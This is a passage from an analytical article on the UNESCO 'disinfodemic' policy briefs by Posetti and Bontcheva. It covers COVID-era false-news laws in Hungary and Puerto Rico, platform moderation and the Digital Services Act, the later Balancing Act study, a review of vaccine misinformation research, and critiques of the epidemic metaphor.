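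CIMA also cites an analysis that found more than 300 arrests for spreading misinformation about COVID-19. Not all of those arrested were journalists or critics. In Morocco, police arrested a dozen people, some of whom had claimed that the disease did not exist. Arresting them may still fail the test of proportionality, but it differs from arresting a reporter. CIMA also cites the Committee to Protect Journalists, which recorded 22 journalists imprisoned on false-information charges from 2011 to 2015 and 225 from 2016 to 2022. Those charges cover all subjects, not just the pandemic.

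### Hungary

Such a law can have effects without convictions, as in Hungary. In March 2020 the Hungarian parliament added to the criminal code an offence that applies during a state of emergency. The text, quoted in *On the Constitutionality of the Punishment of Scaremongering* (Koltay, 2021), covers anyone who, before a large audience, spreads an untrue or distorted fact capable of hindering "the efficiency of protection". The penalty is one to five years in prison.

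The Constitutional Court upheld the offence that July but read it narrowly, so that it applies only when a person knows the statement is false. It does not cover criticism of the government, predictions, speculation about data the government has not released, or facts that are still in dispute. Koltay concludes that prosecutors cannot use the offence to stifle public debate, which is correct under the court's reading.

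By then the police had been investigating people for months. Euronews (2020) reported in mid-May that they had questioned 16 people and detained several for hours over social media posts. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* reports 134 criminal investigations by July, most of them into people who had criticised the government's handling of the pandemic.

One of the people police detained was János Csóka-Szűcs, an activist in the town of Gyula. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Courageous civilian defies scaremongering accusation during COVID-19* describes how police raided and searched his home early on 13 May 2020 and took his laptop and phone. He had written in a closed Facebook group that, according to the news, Gyula would free more than 1,000 hospital beds, which meant sending dying patients home. The mayor had reported him. Human Rights Watch confirms that the government had ordered hospitals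 to free two-thirds of their beds and that hospitals had sent home patients who needed constant care.

Csóka-Szűcs complained, and within two days the prosecutor's office found that he had stated nothing false and committed no crime. The police had accused him under an older scaremongering provision, so this is not strictly a case under the new law, but the prosecutors also considered the new offence and ruled it out. He got his property back, but the raid gave anyone in Gyula who heard about it a reason to keep quiet about the hospital.

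This is what Posetti and Bontcheva feared. Agnes Urban of the research group Mertek Media Monitor told Wiseman that journalists could hardly find anyone in the health or education systems who would talk to them. When Koltay wrote, the official database contained no judgments in scaremongering cases, so fear of the law seems to have mattered more than its use in court. Hungarian reporters also faced pressure that did not depend on the law on pandemic falsehoods. *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán's defeat* (Spike, 2026) describes smear campaigns and an espionage complaint against the investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi, who left for Poland and returned after Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election.

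Other governments backed down sooner. Bolivia repealed its restrictions in May 2020 after protests from journalists' organisations and international pressure, and Serbia withdrew an order centralising pandemic information within days. Puerto Rico's 2020 law punished people who knowingly spread false information that created an imminent risk to safety, health or property. A district court did not permanently block it until March 2023, and a federal appeals court agreed with that decision on 4 August 2026. According to the ACLU of Puerto Rico's *Federal Appeals Court Unanimously Strikes Down Puerto Rico's COVID-Era Censorship Law*, the appeals judges noted that prosecutors could have used the law against people who disagreed with the government about masks, and even against jokes and satire. The Hungarian court had relied heavily on the requirement that speakers know their statement is false,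 but the American judges did not think such a requirement was enough.

### Platforms after April 2020

Evidence that platforms did too little was already available when the briefs came out. In the Reuters Institute's sample of fact-checked falsehoods, 59% of the false posts on Twitter were still up without a warning label, compared with 27% on YouTube and 24% on Facebook.

The best example of a platform removing too much concerns the origin of the virus. In February 2021 Facebook began deleting claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped that May, citing the investigations then under way. Many of the deleted posts were probably wrong, but Facebook had cut off discussion of a question that scientists and governments were still debating.

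These criticisms are compatible because a company can miss thousands of falsehoods while also deleting legitimate posts, especially if software does most of the moderation. Radu cites Facebook's report that automated systems detected 88.8% of the hate speech and disinformation it removed in one quarter, but the figure does not show how many removals were mistaken. Radu also expected some of the temporary reliance on automation to become permanent.

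The companies later dropped many of their measures against false information. Twitter (now X), which Elon Musk had just bought, stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules in November 2022. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users. That September YouTube offered creators banned under its discontinued COVID-19 rules a way to return. People who thought the platforms had censored too much welcomed these decisions. For fact-checkers, the decisions confirmed a weakness in the briefs' advice, because a platform can stop funding them whenever it chooses.

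The European Union has made some of the briefs' recommendations compulsory. Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken (2025) explain in *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* that platforms must now give users specific reasons for removing or demoting their posts. Early research suggests that these reasons are often short and automatically generated. Users can complain free of charge to a system that qualified staff supervise, and can then go to an independent body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. The largest platforms must also open data to approved researchers who study risks to society. This partly provides the data exchanges that Posetti and Bontcheva proposed, but the researchers must be independent of commercial interests, a condition that many newspapers would struggle to meet.

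The same law can also help governments suppress speech. It treats any content that breaks the law of any member state as illegal, and several member states have "false news" offences. In Cyprus, for instance, it is a crime to spread news that could damage the public's trust in the state. National authorities, including the police, can order a platform to act against illegal posts. Private individuals can report such posts, and a platform that leaves a properly reported post up may become liable for it. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues argue that this gives platforms an incentive to remove the post.

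## How were the briefs received and used?

Groups working on press freedom and health communication noticed the briefs quickly but mostly published descriptions of them, and independent assessments are scarce. Many of the warnings about laws and platforms proved accurate, but that doesn't show that governments or companies had read the briefs.

### Notice

The online catalogue CommBox lists French, Portuguese and Spanish editions of the first brief, under an open licence that lets anyone republish or adapt the text. By July 2020 The Compass for SBC was offering both briefs to health communicators as a training resource in English, French and Spanish. Its short entry describes the briefs but does not evaluate them.

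Press-freedom groups mostly repeated what the authors had written. *New Research Highlights Journalism's Critical Role in Fighting COVID-19 Disinformation*, from the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda, is largely the authors' text. It reproduces 20 of the shortlisted recommendations but none of those for researchers. It also keeps the asterisk beside the request to recognise journalists as key workers but omits the explanation that this was the authors' advice and not UNESCO's, so a reader would reasonably have taken it for UN policy.

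Some other notices came from organisations connected with the work. The Centre for Freedom of the Media announced a publication by two of its own members, and EU DisinfoLab listed one it had contributed to.

Bissera Zankova of the group Media 21 wrote fuller accounts in June 2020, with one post on each brief. Both are sympathetic summaries rather than reviews. The post on the first brief mentions state aid or tax relief for news media, which the briefs treat more favourably than criminal law. A newspaper association had found examples in Denmark, Belgium, Hungary and Italy. Zankova writes that such aid can work if it is transparent, impartial and independent. Those conditions matter in a country like Hungary, where parliament had just made it a crime to spread certain falsehoods during an emergency. The other post, *Disinfodemic responses* (2020), introduces the second brief as an assessment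 of the risks of restrictive measures.

Some later researchers borrowed the word "disinfodemic". *Addressing infodemic for pandemic preparedness in the digital age*, a study of Middle Africa, credits it to "Posetti and Kalina", mistaking Bontcheva's first name for her surname. It sets out a "theory of disinfodemic" with four components: a new disease, conspiracy theories, conflict and social media. In this theory, a new disease gives conspiracy theories room to grow, social media spread them, and conflict makes people readier to accept them because they have lost trust in governments and global institutions. This fits COVID-19 well enough, but the disease doesn't have to be new. Conspiracy theories about water fluoridation, one of the cases behind the older word "misinfodemics", concern tooth decay, which is not a new disease.

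Official agreement with the briefs is easier to find than evidence of their influence. In June 2020, more than 130 UN member countries and observers called on states to counter disinformation and to base their responses on freedom of expression and the protection of journalists. Posetti and Bontcheva had recommended much the same in April, but these were already established UN principles. The clearest official citation of the briefs is in *Balancing Act*, the larger study by the same team.

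### *Balancing Act*

The briefs used research from the larger study, which was still unfinished. When the team completed the study, they cited both briefs and added short case studies on COVID-19. The Commission's page for the study has the date 22 September 2020, while the Brussels School of Governance, where Trisha Meyer worked, gives 29 September as the launch date. Bontcheva and Posetti edited the 348-page study, and Meyer led the chapters on what governments and platforms were doing.

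The study lists eleven kinds of response, one more than the briefs. The addition is electoral responses, which are measures to detect, track and counter falsehoods during elections. Bontcheva and colleagues gave elections their own category because of what is at stake for democracy and citizens' rights. But this category is defined by the occasion rather than the type of response, and the team acknowledge that it combines fact-checking, law, curation and technology. A newspaper's checks on candidates' claims, for example, belong under both fact-checking and elections. Since the study was under way before the pandemic, Posetti and Bontcheva may have left elections out of the briefs rather than added them to the study later.

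Some of the other changes fix weaknesses in the first brief. The team moved orchestrated campaigns to a separate list of practices, leaving three formats instead of four. They also divided the format for misleading images and videos, separating real pictures shown out of context from trimmed clips, staged videos, edited images and computer-generated fakes. A fact-checker could now file the old hurricane photograph of vegan food separately from a deepfake. Bontcheva and colleagues also acknowledge "genuine grey areas" between proven truth and demonstrated falsehood, which the first brief's lists did not cover. They warn that measures which ignore these areas can stifle legitimate debate.

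The team also replaced the briefs' four-stage model with a more detailed one of instigators, agents, messages, intermediaries and targets. If a scammer sells a fake cure through a copied health agency site, the scammer is the instigator, and a firm hired to promote the link with bots is an agent. The page is the message, the search engine that lists it is an intermediary, and the buyer is a target. The questions about instigators include why they are spreading the falsehood and whether they mean to harm or mislead, both of which the briefs' definition of disinformation leaves out.

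The most practical addition is the set of 23 questions for testing whether a response respects freedom of expression. Some are about how a government made the measure, such as whether it consulted civil society and allowed time for debate. Others are about whether a restriction is narrowly defined, proportionate and limited in time, whether it exempts journalism, and whether it can be reversed if it does more harm than good. The twelfth is whether police, prosecutors and judges receive guidance and training. Training on the limits of the law might have kept Hungarian police from raiding the home of the activist János Csóka-Szűcs over a Facebook post.

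The 23 questions have no weights and no pass mark, so a government could point to many favourable answers for consulting widely, publishing reports and training its police, while still threatening people with ten years in prison for a mistaken remark. None of them directly addresses whether the response reduces disinformation, although elsewhere in the study the team urge everyone who responds to disinformation to monitor whether their efforts work.

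### A review of vaccine research

*The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) made the most substantial outside use of the briefs. It reviewed 102 studies published in English up to August 2022 and sorted the proposed solutions into the second brief's four groups of responses, adding a fifth for spreading trustworthy information.

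More studies discussed the fifth group, providing trustworthy information, than any other. In their text, Zhao and colleagues count 39 such studies, compared with 20 for supporting audiences, 11 for cutting the production and distribution of misinformation, seven for identifying it, and six for regulating the people who produce and distribute it. The counts in their table are lower, with 23 for trustworthy information, but the order is the same. Posetti and Bontcheva did ask governments to release more data and platforms to make reliable journalism easier to find. But a doctor's short video explaining how vaccines work, without rebutting any particular claim, has no obvious place among their ten responses. Adding the fifth group brings the scheme closer to the WHO's idea of an infodemic, in which people also need help finding what is true.

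Zhao and colleagues borrowed the scheme but not the briefs' definition. They define misinformation as false or inaccurate information "deliberately intended to deceive", which is close to what most writers call disinformation. They apply the word to beliefs people reported in surveys, though someone who sincerely believes a vaccine alters DNA is not trying to deceive anyone. The briefs' definition, which does not depend on intent, would have suited their material better.

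Of the 102 studies, 65 proposed solutions, but only nine tested any. Posetti and Bontcheva had acknowledged in April 2020 that many responses were in use without evidence that they worked. More than two years later, researchers were still testing few of the solutions they proposed. The table shows what those nine studies found.

| Measure | Closest response in the briefs | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
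| Debunking messages or videos | Fact-checking | Four experiments | Reduced belief in misinformation in all four |
| Inoculation messages | Education | Three experiments | Protected people in two; in the third, worked only in combination with comments |
| Warnings on posts | Credibility labels | One experiment | Covers that people had to click through helped; tags did not |
| Twitter's policies | Curation | One observational study | Limited effect |

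The debunking results support the briefs' emphasis on fact-checking. In one of the four experiments, however, debunking slightly reduced the intention to get vaccinated among people who strongly believed the misinformation, although it worked well for those who didn't. A campaign that measured only belief could miss this effect. In another experiment, people with strong party loyalties found a debunk more credible when it came from media that shared their politics. This complicates the briefs' advice to promote "credible" news, because people disagree about which news is credible.

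An inoculation message warns people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they meet it. In the third inoculation experiment, the message had no significant effect alone but helped when participants also read or wrote comments about it. The result for warnings comes from a single experiment, but it matters to platforms because a small tag is easier to add than a cover that hides the post, less intrusive, and less of an obstacle to lawful speech.

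The review's nine tests are too few to rank the responses described in the briefs, and none involved a criminal law. The review therefore can't show whether the laws Posetti and Bontcheva warned about reduced misinformation, and a government could not cite it to defend those laws.

The review by Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence of harm than the briefs did. It cites an experiment in the United Kingdom and the United States in which exposure to misinformation reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by around 6%. Another 29 studies linked misinformation with reluctance to get vaccinated or negative views of vaccines. Most of that evidence is observational, so some of it may reflect people who already distrusted vaccines and looked for information that supported their view.

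### The word and its rivals

"Disinfodemic" never became as popular as "infodemic". Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, credited Posetti and Bontcheva with the new word. They compared Google searches for "infodemic", "disinfodemic" and "misinfodemic" from January to mid-July 2020 and found that "infodemic" dominated. They suggested that people preferred it because it is shorter. That may have helped, but the WHO had also been using "infodemic" for longer and had a much larger audience.

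Hu and colleagues regret that the WHO, UNESCO and others pursued the same mission in "diverse voices", and recommend a uniform one. Shared wording would be simpler for the public, but "infodemic" and "disinfodemic" refer to different problems, so replacing one with the other would change which problem is being discussed.

Most of the study by Hu and colleagues concerns names for the disease, such as "Wuhan pneumonia" and "Chinese coronavirus". This is relevant to the first brief, in which Posetti and Bontcheva object to the label "Chinese virus". For each name, Hu and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from the daily number of searches. It is 0 if people search for the name equally often every day and close to 1 if nearly all the searches fall on one day. "Wuhan pneumonia" scored 0.73 and "COVID-19" scored 0.44. Hu and colleagues conclude that people were more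 divided over the stigmatising names.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because the calculation measures how searches cluster in time, not how much people disagree. The WHO's neutral but temporary name, "2019-nCoV", scored 0.63, higher than "Wuhan coronavirus" at 0.60, probably because people searched for it heavily for a few weeks and then stopped. Many may have used "Wuhan pneumonia" simply because the WHO did not announce the name "COVID-19" until 11 February. The objection to "Chinese virus" is still reasonable, but it depends on the harm the label does to people, which search data cannot measure.

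### The case against the epidemic metaphor

Felix Simon, a communication researcher at Oxford, and Chico Camargo, a computer scientist at Exeter, object to comparing information with an epidemic. They first made the argument at length in the journal article *Autopsy of a metaphor* (Simon and Camargo, 2021). They criticize the term "infodemic", so their argument applies to the briefs only indirectly. But Posetti and Bontcheva's term "disinfodemic" makes the same comparison, and they also wrote of the "viral load" of disinformation and of laws presented as "cures".

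Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, point out that information comes from many independent sources with different aims, which makes it hard to decide what belongs to an infodemic. An epidemic, by contrast, has a well-defined cause, such as a virus that scientists can sequence and trace. This criticism hardly weakens the briefs, because Posetti and Bontcheva describe falsehoods from scammers, trolls, news media and officials, and never look for a single cause.

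Simon and Camargo also argue that people choose what to read, believe and share, rather than catching ideas as they catch a virus. The briefs' disease vocabulary conflicts with their own fourth group of responses, which includes appealing to people's ethics and teaching them to check web addresses. Those responses would be pointless if people had no choice about what they believed.

The objection about how information spreads is more damaging. A virus usually passes from person to person, but one article or tweet can reach a huge audience at once. In the Reuters Institute's sample, the minority of falsehoods that came from prominent people drew most of the engagement. People who picture an outbreak tend to worry about ordinary people forwarding messages and overlook the famous person who posted the claim. The briefs are open to this criticism because neither of their lists sorts falsehoods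 by who spreads them.

A metaphor with these flaws can still be useful. Simon and Camargo accept that epidemiological models can help researchers understand how information spreads. "Inoculation" is also a medical metaphor, and the technique it describes worked in two of the three experiments that Zhao and colleagues reviewed.

Camargo and Simon also argue, in *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?* (2021), that the evidence for an exceptional and dangerous flood of information is thin. In several countries, many people turned to established news sources and health experts, and told researchers that the news media had helped them understand the crisis, but Camargo and Simon note that Brazil, India and the United States "tell a different story". It is hard to tell from existing measurements how large the flood was. In the surveys that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the share of the general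 population with some false belief about the vaccines ranged from 2.5% to 55.4%, partly because researchers classified beliefs differently.

This argument weakens the WHO's claim more than it weakens the briefs, which are about falsehoods, not the amount of information. Even if most of the public copes well, a small number of falsehoods could still lead some people to drink methanol and die. But the argument does count against the claim in UNESCO's publicity for the briefs that disinformation was "impeding access to trustworthy sources".

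Finally, Camargo and Simon warn that alarm about an infodemic can give political leaders cover for censorship, and they point to the decrees and emergency laws of 2020. Posetti and Bontcheva largely answer this concern in their second brief, much of which covers the dangers of such laws. In the article that Media Rights Agenda reprinted, they also used the infodemic metaphor to criticize governments, warning that some supposed cures could "hobble the work of journalists".

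It is also unclear how much the metaphor contributed to those laws. Governments were already passing laws against false information before 2020, and the pandemic itself gave them a strong pretext. But a minister who wants such a law could quote the phrase "more toxic and more deadly" from the first brief and leave out the warnings in the second. Camargo and Simon recommend plainer terms, such as "false information", "propaganda" and "conspiracy theory". Posetti and Bontcheva already use a plain term, "COVID-19 disinformation", in the subtitles of both briefs.
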